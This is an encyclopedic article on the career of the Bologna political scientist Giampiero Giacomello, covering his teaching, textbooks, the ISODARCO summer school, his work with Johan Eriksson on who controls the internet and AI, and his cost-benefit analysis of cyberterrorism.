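# Giampiero Giacomello: career and work on the internet, cyber security, military technology and AI

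## Education, posts, teaching and editorial work

Giampiero Giacomello is an associate professor of political science at the University of Bologna. He has researched the politics of computer networks since the 1990s, and his more recent writing and teaching also cover autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence (AI).

His discipline is international relations (IR), the branch of political science that studies politics between states and across borders. IR scholars fall roughly into three schools. Realists put state power first, so they are interested in a new technology mainly for the advantage it gives one state over another. Liberals stress interdependence among many kinds of actor, including companies and international organisations. Constructivists study shared ideas and language, such as how officials come to describe a software flaw as a threat to the nation. Giacomello also works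 in strategic studies, which examines how states and armed groups use and threaten military force for political ends. Much of his writing on computer security concerns critical infrastructure, the systems a society cannot do without, such as power, water, banking and communications. The computer networks among these systems are called critical information infrastructure.

### Training

Giacomello took a first degree in political science at the University of Padua, according to the curriculum vitae on the University of Bologna's *Giampiero Giacomello* page. His thesis was on the European peace movements of 1980 to 1985, a period of mass protest against new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. He then took a master's degree in international affairs at the School of Advanced International Studies of Johns Hopkins University, whose Bologna centre gave him a fellowship for 1988/89. His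 master's thesis set out a model of "defensive defence" for NATO. Supporters of this idea wanted armies that could stop an invasion but were badly equipped to launch one, so that the other side would have less reason to feel threatened and arm in return.

Both theses are about armed force and how to restrain it. Giacomello came to the internet from peace research and military strategy, which helps explain why so much of the later work treats networks as a security problem.

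The internet became Giacomello's main subject with his doctorate at the European University Institute in Florence. He defended his thesis, *The digital challenge: national governments and the control of the Internet* (Giacomello, 2001), on 17 September 2001. His supervisor was Thomas Risse, a constructivist scholar of international relations, and his co-supervisor was the sociologist Richard Breen. The other members of the examining board were Gary Chapman of the University of Texas at Austin and Giorgio Natalicchi of the University of Florence. Routledge published the thesis as *National governments and the control of the internet* (2005). A library record for the book gives his year of birth as 1959.

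### Posts

From 1994 to 1997 Giacomello was a research fellow at Bologna's Center for Central European and Balkan Studies, where he worked on the political economy of Central Eastern Europe, trade in high technology, and telecommunications.

Giacomello's part-time teaching overlapped with his doctorate and continued after it. He taught international relations and contemporary Eastern Europe at the Bologna centre of Dickinson College, an American liberal arts college, from 1996 to 2003. Between 2000 and 2002 he taught a module on the social and economic effects of computing, "From ENIAC to the Internet", in the computer science department at Pisa. He taught European integration and EU policy for James Madison University's programmes in Florence from 2002 to 2012, with a gap. In 2001 and 2002 he and Francesco Strazzari led a project for the charity Caritas Italiana on how the public sees remote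 civil wars.

Two stays in the United States turned Giacomello's work towards conflict in computer networks. In the summer of 2002 he was a visiting scholar at Columbia University, on a Social Science Research Council fellowship, for a project called "Measuring Cyber War". He planned to build a database for comparing countries' cyberwar capabilities. In 2004 he held a postdoctoral post in the Peace Studies Program at Cornell University, where he organised and chaired a workshop on 11 November on the "definitions, myths and realities" of cyberterrorism. Cyberterrorism here means attacks by terrorists on or through computer networks that aim to cause serious harm, and does not include terrorists' use of the internet for propaganda. The author's note to *National Governments and Control of the Internet* already lists computer networks and cyberterrorism among his research interests, along with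 international security.

Giacomello became an assistant professor at the University of Bologna in November 2005, after teaching strategic studies and related subjects there as an adjunct since 2002. His curriculum vitae, whose last entries end in 2012, still lists the assistant professorship as his current post, but he was an associate professor by 2018, according to the contributors' note in Foradori and Giacomello (2018), *Fighting nuclear proliferation through education*. The note also mentions visiting professorships in the United States and Europe, the co-editorship of the journal *Defence Studies*, and five years as a contributor to *Freedom on the Net*, a survey of internet freedom by the American organisation Freedom House. The University of Bologna lists formal collaborations with the Swedish Defence University, Södertörn University College and the US Army War College.

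### Courses

The University of Bologna lists three courses that Giacomello taught in 2025/26: an undergraduate introduction to international politics in the autumn, and two master's courses in the spring, "International Security" and "Cybersecurity and Cyberwarfare".

The cybersecurity course, which Giacomello shares with Gian Piero Siroli, has run since 2019. The University of Trento's *The dark side of digital technologies* describes Siroli as a member of Bologna's physics department and the computer security officer for CMS, an experiment at the European particle physics laboratory CERN. Siroli (2023), in *Cybersecurity and cyberwarfare*, describes two 20-hour modules taken mostly by political and social science students, with some computer scientists. He had taught a similar course in Pisa's computer science department from 1999 to 2008, so he and Giacomello were on the same department's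 programme for a time. At Bologna, it is a little surprising that Siroli, the physicist, teaches most of the classes on war and spying, which cover the theory of cyberwar, the states and groups that wage it, the Stuxnet weapon, surveillance and arms control. Giacomello, a political scientist, teaches network analysis, threat modelling, critical infrastructure and the class on military AI.

That last class covers AI in the armed forces and lethal autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. The class was already in the University of Bologna's *Cybersecurity and Cyberwarfare* syllabus for 2022/23, and it has stayed. Other parts of the syllabus have changed, as the comparison below shows.

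| Class | 2022/23 | 2023/24 and 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI and autonomous weapons | one | one | one |
| Electronic warfare and cyberspace | none | one | one |
| Myths and reality of cybercrime | one | one | none |
| Myths and reality of cyberterrorism | one | one | none |
| Privacy and data protection | one | one | none |
| AI and cybersecurity research | none | none | two, and an in-class test |
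| Laboratories | two | one | one |

The programme changed little in 2023/24, when the University of Bologna's catalogue added a class on electronic warfare and dropped a laboratory on anonymous browsing and the "deep web". (Siroli's own list of November 2023 still has the older programme.) The university's list of classes for 2024/25 is the same as the year before. In its 2025/26 syllabus, "AI and CyberSec Research" fills the three places previously held by Giacomello's classes on cybercrime, cyberterrorism and privacy. Seven of the twenty classes carry his initials alone in both 2024/25 and 2025/26. One of those seven dealt with AI in 2024/25, and four do in 2025/26, if the test counts as a class. Siroli's nine classes kept their titles.

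This is a real shift, but the list is marked as tentative, and a title like "AI and CyberSec Research" could mean research on AI as a threat to networks or the use of AI tools to study them. The course's stated aims did not change. They already mentioned AI and military affairs, and the two teachers still promise that students will learn to "debunk most myths and lies that abound in this field". Students can also still read about the dropped subjects in one of the two set books. But Giacomello dropped the cyberterrorism class to make room for AI after some twenty years with the topic. The class had nearly the same title as the Cornell workshop of 2004.

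Students write a research paper of at least 6,000 words, or 8,000 for theoretical or historical subjects. They also get a brief look at tools such as Wireshark, which records network traffic, and Tor, which hides a user's location. Giacomello and Siroli call the course "quite experimental", since few social science departments offer anything like it.

"International Security" is a more traditional course. The University of Bologna's syllabus for 2026/27 defines the field by the role and functions of military forces in international politics. A short first part covers theories of war, chiefly those of the ancient Chinese writer Sun Tzu and of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* treats war as an instrument of politics. The longer second part applies them to modern warfare, military doctrines, weapons of mass destruction, guerrilla war and terrorism. The course includes,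 if possible, a field trip to the Gothic Line, the German defences of 1944-45 in the Apennines near Bologna. For the exam, each student analyses a modern conflict or campaign in a paper of 25 pages, or 30 for those who do not attend. The paper must include Clausewitz. The syllabus mentions AI only as a writing aid. Students may use ChatGPT, Gemini and other AI tools if they say in footnotes where they did so.

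### Textbooks and the middle-powers series

Giacomello's textbooks are also divided between classical strategy and computer security. He and Gianmarco Badialetti wrote the *Manuale di studi strategici* (Handbook of Strategic Studies), first published in 2010, with a second edition in 2016 and a third in October 2024. The publisher's description of the third edition (Giacomello and Badialetti, 2024) defines strategy as the logic of using military force and, above all, the policies that govern force and coordinate it with a state's other instruments of power. ASERI's *International Relations and Political Science* page lists the book in a series directed by the political scientist Vittorio Emanuele Parsi. The University of Florence has assigned it for a course on the evolution of warfare.

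The tables of contents of the three editions of the *Manuale di studi strategici* give a fair idea of what Giacomello and Badialetti thought had changed in war. The 2010 edition had a chapter on numbers and war, with game theory and a worked example of Lanchester's equations, which model how two forces wear each other down. It closed with a chapter on peacekeeping, under the heading of instruments for limiting wars. The second edition dropped both chapters and added a final part, "the new norm", with a single chapter on hybrid wars and the return of mass, that is, of large armies. The third edition added a chapter on the attack on Ukraine. Each edition has one box on cyberwar, inside the chapter on air and naval power, and no chapter or box title mentions AI. This is little space for computer networks from an author who had by then spent more than two decades on them, but it fits the scepticism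 about cyber threats in his research articles.

Giacomello wrote *Cybersicurezza: che cos'è e come funziona* (Cybersecurity: what it is and how it works) with Gabriele D'Angelo. The University of Bologna's publication list gives its date as 2023 and its length as 272 pages. The book is for general readers and covers topics from the privacy of communications and internet voting to cybercrime, cyberterrorism and cyberweapons. It is one of the two set books for the Bologna course. Siroli and Gramaglia (2023) contributed the part on cyberwarfare, *Cyber-warfare e armi cibernetiche*. An earlier collection, *Sicurezza globale* (Foradori and Giacomello, 2015), covers economic, environmental and social dangers as well as war between states.

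Giacomello's main editorial work in recent years is the book series *Foreign Policies of the Middle Powers*, which has little to do with technology. He edits it with Bertjan Verbeek, professor of international relations at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Middle powers are states that rank below the great powers but have more influence than small ones, and the editors call them the "ugly ducklings" of international relations theory. Their own volume in the series, *Middle Powers in Asia and Europe in the 21st Century* (2020), has a chapter on the Netherlands by Verbeek and one on Sweden by Johan Eriksson, who regularly writes with Giacomello about the internet. Giacomello and Verbeek conclude from nine cases in the Near East, East Asia and Europe that such states matter either as aspiring global middle powers, as pivots of their region, or as leaders in a niche. The bookseller Akademibokhandeln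 also lists two titles in the series on Italian foreign policy and one, announced for 2026, on mergers of aid and diplomacy ministries.

### ISODARCO

Giacomello pursued his interests in both arms control and computing at a summer school, the International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts (ISODARCO). The school grew out of a 1962 conversation between two Italian physicists, Edoardo Amaldi and Carlo Schaerf, who wanted to give people outside government the technical knowledge to discuss nuclear weapons. According to ISODARCO's own history, the first course was held at Frascati, near Rome, in June 1966, with 45 people from 11 countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain. The format has barely changed. Lecturers receive hospitality but no fee. They speak for 45 minutes and then take part in a 45-minute discussion, in which the chair calls on younger participants first. Nobody may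 attribute remarks to the speaker who made them.

For ISODARCO's fiftieth anniversary, Giacomello edited an anthology of its lectures with Paolo Foradori and Alessandro Pascolini, and wrote the history of the school with Foradori. Foradori and Giacomello count 53 summer and winter courses, 15 seminars in China, 29 books and about 3,000 speakers and participants from some 80 countries. They argue that the school built a transnational network of experts whose technical knowledge made them appear apolitical, so the governments of the nuclear powers listened to them. They also warn that experts have a motive to keep what they know to themselves, because a public that understood the subject would need them less, and they see teaching as the remedy.

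The network's influence is harder to establish. Most of the witnesses in the article lectured or studied at ISODARCO, and Giacomello had taught there too. The best outside support comes from a book by Evan Medeiros of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He found that the seminars in China, which began in 1988, gave Chinese specialists their first substantial contact with foreign arms-control experts. This is good evidence that ideas spread, but weaker evidence that they changed any government's decisions.

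ISODARCO held its first course on emerging technologies at Rovereto in 1999, and Giacomello taught seminars there on the history of computing and on computer simulation. Siroli also lectured in this series, as did Chapman, who sat on Giacomello's doctoral board in 2001. In January 2017 Giacomello directed a course himself, with Riccardo Antonini of the Italian prime minister's office. The description of ISODARCO's *Advanced and Cyber Weapons Systems* raises the question of whether the speed of future conflicts will require armies to take humans "out-of-the-loop". This would be quite dangerous, according to the description, because autonomous systems will suffer from unreliable hardware, programming errors, deception and hacking. That is an engineering argument, but ISODARCO's programme shows that other speakers made a moral and legal case. The philosopher Peter Asaro spoke on autonomous weapons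 and the public conscience, and Guglielmo Tamburrini on ethical and legal reasons for a ban. Giacomello chaired the session "From drones to killer robots?", by the German political scientist Frank Sauer.

AI has since become central to the school's programme. Latella (2025), in *Peace and Stability in the Age of Militarized AI and Cyber-conflicts*, invited students to the 63rd course, which Siroli, Tamburrini and Latella organised at Volterra in August 2025. IRPA's notice, *63rd Course of the International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts*, lists among the course's subjects AI that advises commanders in battle, AI in nuclear early warning, and how to preserve human control as AI speeds up the fighting.

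## Who controls the internet and AI: the work with Johan Eriksson

For more than two decades Giacomello has asked whether states, companies or users decide how digital technologies develop. In the book that grew out of his doctorate, he described governments that wanted to control the internet but needed private companies to protect it, and campaigners who sometimes stopped governments from controlling it. Twenty years later he and the Swedish political scientist Johan Eriksson concluded that governments and companies steer AI, and that users have little say.

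### Governments and the early internet

In the 1990s many writers on technology expected the internet to weaken the state whatever governments did. Giacomello and Mendez (2001), in *Cuius Regio, Eius Religio, Omnium Spatium?*, contrast this belief with the hypothesis that "politics matters". Under this hypothesis, a country's institutions and the bargaining among its interest groups determine how the internet affects sovereignty (the state's claim to be the highest authority on its own territory), and a state might even gain authority.

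Their clearest example of a state keeping control was a lawsuit against Yahoo!, an American company. In April 2000 three French anti-racist and Jewish associations sued it for hosting auctions of Nazi memorabilia, because French law forbids the exhibition of objects that incite racial hatred. Yahoo! replied that it could not filter everything. The court gave the company three months to block access to the auctions, and in January 2001 Yahoo! agreed to stop the sales. Giacomello and Mendez explain this with the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith's argument that a government cannot prevent every transaction, but can discourage most of them by going after a foreign company's local assets or punishing residents who use the service.

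Taxation, by contrast, was an area where states risked losing power. Governments could still tax residents and physical goods, but music, films and services were starting to cross borders as encrypted data that customs officers could not see. Giacomello and Mendez thought that a lasting loss of revenue could destroy state sovereignty. Cybercrime weakened states that acted alone, because criminals worked across borders and police forces could not, but states might regain some power through a treaty like the one the Council of Europe was then drafting.

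Giacomello and Mendez called their article a "plausibility probe" and picked its four cases because the outcomes differed. The Yahoo! case is enough to refute the claim that the internet always weakens states, but cases picked in this way cannot show how often it does.

In *National Governments and Control of the Internet* (2005), Giacomello asked why governments would spend money on controlling a network that engineers had designed to route around obstacles. He considered only statutory control, meaning control by the state through its government, and compared nine democracies. The United States, Germany and Italy each have a chapter, and he treats Brazil, Canada, India, the Netherlands, South Africa and Switzerland more briefly. The book's catalogue entry describes it as the first cross-country comparison of internet control. This is probably true only of democracies, since Giacomello refers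 to an "abundant" literature on how autocracies control the internet.

His explanation starts from the fact that the internet is both an infrastructure and a communication medium. Computers break data into small packets and send them along the same wires. The machines that forward these packets do not distinguish a water company's reading from an email to a friend, although losing the reading could matter far more. Governments want to protect the infrastructure because a modern economy depends on it. But it is hard to monitor the infrastructure without also monitoring what people write, so a programme to protect the network can easily become censorship or a violation of privacy.

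Giacomello found that democracies mostly treated threats on the internet as a matter for the police. They worried more about cybercrime, and perhaps cyberterrorism, than about hostile governments attacking their networks. He writes that most of the case studies support this. China, which depended less on computer networks at the time, put controlling content before securing its infrastructure.

The book also has an early version of the scheme that Giacomello and Eriksson later applied to AI. Giacomello divides the internet's stakeholders, the groups with an interest and a say in its development, into governments, technology companies and non-governmental organisations. The last group includes users' associations, consumer groups and civil liberties campaigners, but also terrorists and organised criminals.

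The alliances among these groups changed over time. In the "cryptowars" of the 1990s, companies and civil liberties groups joined forces and defeated the US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption. Giacomello devotes a chapter to the dispute, "Sometimes Security Just Does Not Prevail". The alliance broke up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the government apparently persuaded the industry to put security first, even at the expense of civil liberties.

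In both periods, the side that the companies joined won. These are only two episodes in one country, but they suggest that the companies' support decided the outcome, and that users were strong when they had a rich ally.

### What the three schools explain

Eriksson, who teaches at Södertörn University near Stockholm, came to the subject after studying how politicians describe threats, including how the Swedish authorities framed dangers from information technology. If officials call an incident "cybercrime", they blame criminals and expect the police to act, but if they call it "information warfare", they blame an enemy and the armed forces become responsible.

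Eriksson and Giacomello (2006), in *The Information Revolution, Security, and International Relations*, asked what the main theories of IR could contribute to understanding digital security. Few scholars had tried to connect the two. Specialists in computer security wrote mostly for policymakers and used little theory, and theorists had shown little interest in computers. The Indian political scientist Narottam Gaan (2016) later examined the same question. *Digital Age Security Threats* refers often to Eriksson and Giacomello and describes in some detail where each school of theory helps and where it fails.

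Realists can explain why armies want the technology. To a realist, an attack on an enemy's computers is "old wine in new bottles", because armed forces already jammed each other's radio signals in the Second World War. Eriksson and Giacomello give this view some support when they observe that people still generally see states as the most important potential enemy, able to disable another country's critical infrastructure. But realists tend to classify other digital dangers as economic problems and give little weight to anyone except states, so they have little to say about a company that owns the network under attack or a criminal group that breaks into it.

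Eriksson and Giacomello point to two trends that fit liberal theory: governments increasingly provide services together with private firms, and the civil and military spheres are merging. Most military communications, for example, travel over civilian networks. Liberals' weakness is their optimism. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the best-known theorists of interdependence, updated their theory for the internet but treated vulnerability mainly as an economic cost. Nye also expected global communication to strengthen "soft power", a country's ability to get what it wants by attraction. Gaan objects that the same channels can carry deception, propaganda and threats.

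Constructivists are best at explaining why some incidents alarm people more than the damage would justify. A defaced government website costs little to repair, but citizens may take the attack as an insult to the nation, like the burning of a flag. Constructivists also study "securitisation", in which politicians justify secrecy, force or intrusions on privacy by presenting an issue as a threat to survival. The scholars who developed this theory had largely ignored the internet, a gap that Eriksson's Swedish research began to fill. But constructivists take no general position on what can count as a threat, so they can show how officials came to fear an attack on the power grid but not whether the grid is in danger.

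In *International Relations and Security in the Digital Age*, Eriksson and Giacomello (2007) applied these ideas to particular cases, collecting chapters on subjects such as al-Qaeda's use of the internet, information technology and security in the Middle East, and the regulation of data flows across borders. They wanted to correct the field's lack of theory and its concentration on the United States. According to the publisher's summary, liberalism and constructivism fare best, while realists contribute mainly on information warfare. Craig and Valeriano later came to a similar view in E-International Relations' *Realism and Cyber Conflict*, arguing that realism helps to raise the key issues but cannot explain how cyber conflicts unfold.

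Eriksson and Giacomello sensibly prefer to combine the schools, but a scholar who may draw on any of three theories can explain almost any outcome after the event. Their approach needed an account of when each kind of actor prevails.

*Who Controls the Internet?* (Eriksson, Giacomello and colleagues, 2009) is a written exchange among six scholars in the journal *International Studies Review*. Two of the other contributors, Hamoud Salhi and Myriam Dunn Cavelty, had already written for the 2007 volume. The subtitle, "Beyond the Obstinacy or Obsolescence of the State", refers to two sweeping views that Eriksson and Giacomello wanted to leave behind. They argued that control varies with time, place and issue, and asked what the key aspects of internet control are, which actors might control which aspects, and under what conditions they are likely to do so. They aimed for "middle-range" theory,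 which covers a limited set of cases.

IR scholars now write about cyber security much more often than they did in 2006, but their theories have changed less. In a 2021 chapter, Eriksson and Lindy Newlove-Eriksson found that the three main schools still treated technology as an outside force acting on politics and paid little attention to the politics that shape it.

### Private owners of public necessities

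The scholars' neglect of companies mattered because companies own most of the infrastructure that governments want to protect. Giacomello had already made this point central to the 2005 book. Private firms owned the largest part of the national networks and wrote the software that ran on them, so a government needed their cooperation to carry out its security policy. When a firm's interests conflicted with national security, the government could not simply overrule it. He concluded that companies would gain an influence over governments "never before seen in history".

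Giacomello himself raises the obvious objection to this bold claim, that states have depended on arms manufacturers and mercenaries for centuries, but he does not fully answer it. One difference is that a state owns and uses the weapons it buys, while a telecommunications company keeps its network and runs it for millions of other customers. The amount of influence also depends on the country. Giacomello notes that Sweden and Switzerland practised "total defence" in the Cold War, with very close cooperation between the state and private business, and that Israel has gone further still. American companies, by contrast, have traditionally been wary of government intervention.

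He also saw that by letting companies into national security policy, governments had unexpectedly made it possible for other outsiders, including users, to follow. Campaigners for privacy and free access cared mostly about content, but nobody could separate content neatly from infrastructure, so a dispute about private email could become one about national security, as in the cryptowars.

In *The Invisible Hand?* (2018), Newlove-Eriksson, Giacomello and Eriksson returned to the subject of private ownership in an article on critical information infrastructures, commercialisation and national security. The title adds a question mark to Adam Smith's image of a market that serves the public good although each trader pursues private gain.

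Giacomello gave his own answer in the chapter "A perfect storm" (2021), on privatisation and partnerships between the state and business. He singles out information networks among critical infrastructures because an attacker can use them to reach the others. He recommends balancing anticipation (preventing foreseeable attacks) with resilience (recovering from those that succeed). He also wants operators to keep infrastructures separate from one another, and partnerships with business to put public security first.

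The advice to separate infrastructures is sound engineering, but following it would undo the arrangement Giacomello described in 2005, in which the utilities' data travel on the same wires as everyone else's. An owner who builds a separate network pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to other people, whose water or electricity stays on. Companies are therefore unlikely to build enough separate networks unless governments require or pay for them, which is probably the best reason to doubt that the market will secure the network on its own.

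### Engineers and a divided network

Eriksson and Giacomello's next two joint chapters were "Cyberspace in Space: Fragmentation, Vulnerability, and Uncertainty" (2022), on outer space, and "Rise of the Nerd: Knowledge, Power and International Relations in a Digital World" (2023), on the power of technical knowledge. The University of Bologna lists both chapters, which are open access.

Giacomello and Mendez had already encountered fragmentation and the power of experts in their 2001 case study of domain names, the addresses people type to reach a website. In 1998, the American government had handed management of these names to ICANN, a private non-profit corporation. ICANN and two bodies that set technical standards, the World Wide Web Consortium and the Internet Engineering Task Force, had become the closest thing the internet had to a government. A state could join the World Wide Web Consortium,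 but only as an ordinary member with no more privileges than a company.

Giacomello and Mendez found that states were resisting this apparent transfer of authority to engineers. European governments had reluctantly accepted private management of domain names and were close to adopting a ".eu" ending outside ICANN's control. In January 2000 a Chinese government agency began testing addresses in Chinese characters. Western registration companies warned that this could end the uniform system of addresses. They had a commercial interest in saying so, but the danger was real, since two incompatible systems would have split the network.

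In 2005 Giacomello noted that experts' power had another limit, because engineers understood the parts of the internet but none could understand the whole. He did not regard experts as neutral either, and in the history of ISODARCO he and Foradori warned that specialists have a motive to keep their knowledge to themselves.

### Users and AI

Eriksson and Giacomello extended their question to AI in *Tales of Cyberspace and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written for a special issue of the journal *Global Policy* on digital authoritarianism. The article compares the development of the internet since the 1990s with that of AI, especially since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. According to the abstract, users helped to create the internet and once had a decisive role in its politics, but with AI they have so far been only consumers. Governments and private companies dominate AI, and debates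 on policy and regulation largely leave out users' groups. Eriksson and Giacomello are concerned that control by a small elite could lead to authoritarian tendencies in AI and in digital technology generally.

The abstract contains two claims about users, one about making the technology and one about influencing the rules for it. Open-weight models, which the abstract does not mention, are an obvious test of the first. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it responds. When a company publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, train it further on new material, remove restrictions and pass on the altered version. This is much closer to what independent programmers did on the early internet than to what a ChatGPT customer does, so "confined to the role of consumers" is too strong a description of what users can do.

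It may still describe what most of them do. Konstantinos Komaitis, a former senior director at the Internet Society, makes an argument similar to Eriksson and Giacomello's. In *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, Komaitis (2026) accepts that open-source models and models that run on a user's own computer can give people more control, but calls them "exceptions rather than the norm".

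Open weights also leave the most important decisions with companies. A company chooses the training data, pays for the computing power and decides whether to publish the result. Users can keep and change a published model, but they cannot make the company publish the next one. On the internet, by contrast, users could build new services on common protocols that no company owned. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, which Giacomello described in 2005 as the most efficient controller of internet content.

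In the 2009 exchange, Eriksson and Giacomello argued that different actors may control different aspects of a technology. Companies control the training of large AI models, but users share control over what happens to a model once its weights are public. "Governments and companies" is therefore a good answer to who controls training, but it leaves out the users who can modify public models.

Komaitis's argument is more vulnerable to this test than Eriksson and Giacomello's. The two write that users are consumers "thus far", which leaves room for change. Komaitis attributes the problem to the design of the technology and describes the most powerful AI systems as "inherently closed". But some companies publish the weights of large models, so keeping a model closed is largely a business decision. Komaitis also calls the chance that AI will on balance help democracy "effectively zero", yet recommends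 public funding for non-profit research, rules that let users move between systems, and a formal role for the public in oversight. These reforms make more sense if the chance is somewhat higher.

Komaitis does identify one way users helped to create AI. The models draw their value from collective data, including what people have written online. But people gain no influence over a model when a company trains it on their forum posts, so this is a weak form of co-creation.

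Eriksson and Giacomello's claim about political influence is harder to test, and open weights are little evidence against it. Someone who can retrain a model at home has no more say in a government's AI law than before. Still, Eriksson and Giacomello may overstate the contrast with the internet. In the cryptowars, users' groups won when the technology industry supported them and lost ground when it changed sides. If that was typical, users never decided internet policy alone, and the difference with AI is that they lack such an ally.

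This would also help to explain the concern about authoritarianism, which elite control alone does not explain. Elected governments and companies run nuclear power and air traffic with little participation by users, and few people would call this authoritarian. The danger is greater when governments and companies want the same thing and nobody else is strong enough to object, as Giacomello thought had happened with civil liberties in the United States after 2001.

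## From doubts about cyberterrorism to a warning about autonomous war

While studying who controls the internet, Giacomello also examined cyberterrorism, one of the dangers governments cited to justify controlling it. In 2004 he concluded that terrorists would gain little by attacking computer networks. In 2021 he warned that war between fully autonomous machines may soon become inevitable. Both times, he reasoned from what an attacker would find useful.

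### Bombs and hackers

Giacomello (2004), in *Bangs for the Buck*, imagined a terrorist group without a state sponsor deciding whether to add network attacks to its arsenal. The public had little reliable information about cyberterrorism. The media exaggerated, officials disliked disclosing weaknesses, and people used the word for anything from teenagers blocking their school's server to the work of professionals. Giacomello took his examples mainly from the United States, which was the country most exposed to such attacks and spent the most on preventing them.

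His imaginary group compares the cost of each option with the return, as a company does before investing. It wants to "break things and kill people", and it considers a power grid, a hydroelectric dam and an air traffic control system. The grid is a poor target because a blackout kills people only indirectly. For the dam, Giacomello assumed two proficient hackers with supporting staff, and drew on a real case in which an insider had sabotaged a dam's controls. Air traffic control would take more hackers, who would have to break in, keep the controllers from noticing and defeat the built-in safety mechanisms.

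In *Reality Check* (2014), Maura Conway, a terrorism scholar at Dublin City University, compares these estimates with the cost of attacks that terrorists have carried out. Her figure for the 1993 bomb also comes from Giacomello.

| Attack | Cost | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking a dam (hypothetical) | $1.2–1.3 million | 50–100 deaths |
| Hacking air traffic control (hypothetical) | $2.5–3 million | 250–500 casualties |
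| World Trade Center truck bomb, 1993 | $400 | 6 deaths, over 1,000 injured |
| Oklahoma City bomb, 1995 | under $5,000 | 168 deaths |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | $400,000–500,000 | nearly 3,000 deaths |

Giacomello wrote that the attack on the dam "would look like an attractive investment" if a suicide bomber could not kill about as many people for a fraction of the money.

The comparison with the truck bomb overstates his case, because the $400 covered only building the bomb, while the hacking estimates include people's pay. The attacks of 11 September are a fairer comparison, because their cost includes the living expenses of nineteen hijackers over nearly two years. Even on the assumptions most favourable to the hackers, an attack on air traffic control would cost about $5,000 per victim, some thirty times the cost per death on 11 September. The estimates are guesses, but they would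 have to be very wrong for the two costs to be equal.

If anything, the cost estimates may be too low. Stuxnet, the program that attacked Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, is the best-documented case of physical damage by network attack. Its makers apparently tested it on a working copy of the Iranian equipment, and Conway estimates that this alone cost tens of millions of dollars. Terrorists might not need a weapon as secret or as precise, so they could probably spend less.

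Giacomello concluded that, for "the time being", the group should keep its bombs and use the internet for a "war of ideas", spreading its beliefs to a wider audience. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of a Hybrid Terrorist Attack on a Power Plant* (Avramenko, 2018) quotes a passage in which the group's planners decide to wait until network attacks are cheap, have certain results and kill people directly.

### Objections and other reasons for doubt

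In a master's thesis at the University of Tartu in Estonia, Valeriia Avramenko objects that Giacomello considered only attacks carried out entirely by computer. A group might instead switch off a power plant's cameras so that a bomber can get closer to the critical equipment, or disable the emergency services' communications during an ordinary bombing. Such small intrusions would cost far less than taking over a dam. This is a good objection to treating cyberterrorism as a choice between hacking and bombs, but it doesn't refute Giacomello's comparison of the two.

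The result also depends on what the terrorists want. The group in Giacomello's analysis judges an attack by how many people it kills, but a group that wanted to ruin an economy might still prefer to attack the grid. The Strategist's *‘Cyber terrorism’*, published by an Australian research institute, cites a study by Lloyd's and Cambridge that put the cost of an attack on the American grid at over $1 trillion in the most extreme case. It also reports that in 2016 the Australian government's cyber security centre expected an attack that could count as cyberterrorism to be possible within two or three years. However, hacking may be the wrong method even for causing a blackout. Schneier's *What Happened to Cyber 9/11?* (2018) quotes the advice that anyone who wants a major power cut should bomb the power lines.

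Cost was probably never the only obstacle. Conway (2011), in *Against Cyberterrorism*, gives three other reasons why such attacks are unlikely. Terrorists lack the skill: in a sample of 404 members of violent Islamist groups, researchers found only eight who had trained in computing. Hiring outside hackers would expose the group to infiltration, and it could not judge how good they were. Most network attacks would also produce no dramatic pictures, and the public might take them for accidents. Conway's example is the blackout in the north-eastern United States in August 2003. Had terrorists caused it, she writes, it would have been a "spectacular failure", because nobody would have known. (She later wrote the "yes" side of a debate, *Is Cyberterrorism a Real Threat?*)

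In *The Information Society and the Danger of Cyberterrorism*, Giacomello (2007) argues that so many people expected cyberterrorism because they were uneasy about machines that seem to think and that few users understand. Journalists knew no more than their readers and picked up catchwords such as "cyberwar".

### Fifteen years later

Giacomello (2023) returned to the forecasts in *More Bucks, Still No Bangs?*, a research note first published online in 2020. He found that some analysts had correctly expected terrorists to use the web, and later social media, for raising money, recruiting and propaganda, "instead of wasting resources in ineffectual cyberattacks against critical infrastructures". But these analysts had not foreseen how successful the propaganda would be.

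This was a major oversight, although it supports the advice that Giacomello's imaginary planners received in 2004, because propaganda was an even better investment than he had thought. The absence of major attacks supports his forecast more than his reasoning, since Conway's obstacles would also have prevented them. Terrorists may not have attacked dams because hacking one was too expensive, or because they did not know how.

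AI now challenges both explanations. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The agency did not identify them as terrorists. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

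Skilled labour was the main expense in Giacomello's estimates, and an AI agent replaces that labour. A thirtyfold fall in the cost of an attack would have seemed fanciful in 2004, but it is conceivable if software does most of a year's work. An agent running on the group's own computers would also avoid the risk of hiring strangers. So the price condition may soon be met, if it has not been already, and Conway's argument about skill is now weaker.

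The other two conditions have changed less. If ordinary precautions stop nearly all the attacks, the results are far from certain, and cheaper intrusions alone do not kill anyone. Planners also compare their options, and AI makes propaganda cheaper too, so cheaper hacking is not necessarily the best choice. Giacomello's conclusion therefore still looks right for attacks meant to kill, but it now depends more on uncertain results and less on money.

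### Technology as power

Giacomello's other warning is about weapons that states can afford but terrorists cannot. He wrote about the geopolitics of autonomous weapons for the Italian review *Limes* in 2017. In 2021 he edited a book on technology and world politics with fellow Italian political scientists Francesco Niccolò Moro and Marco Valigi.

Giacomello, Moro and Valigi (2021), in *Technology and International Relations*, argue that investment in research directly raises a country's economic and military standing. In the introduction, which Giacomello drafted, they point to a belief shared by rich and poor countries that technology will be the defining factor in international politics. They also stress leaders' styles and domestic politics, so they do not think the country with the best research always prevails. In their chapter, Moro and Valigi use intellectual property to map innovation,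 and find Japan, the United States and China ahead of the European Union.

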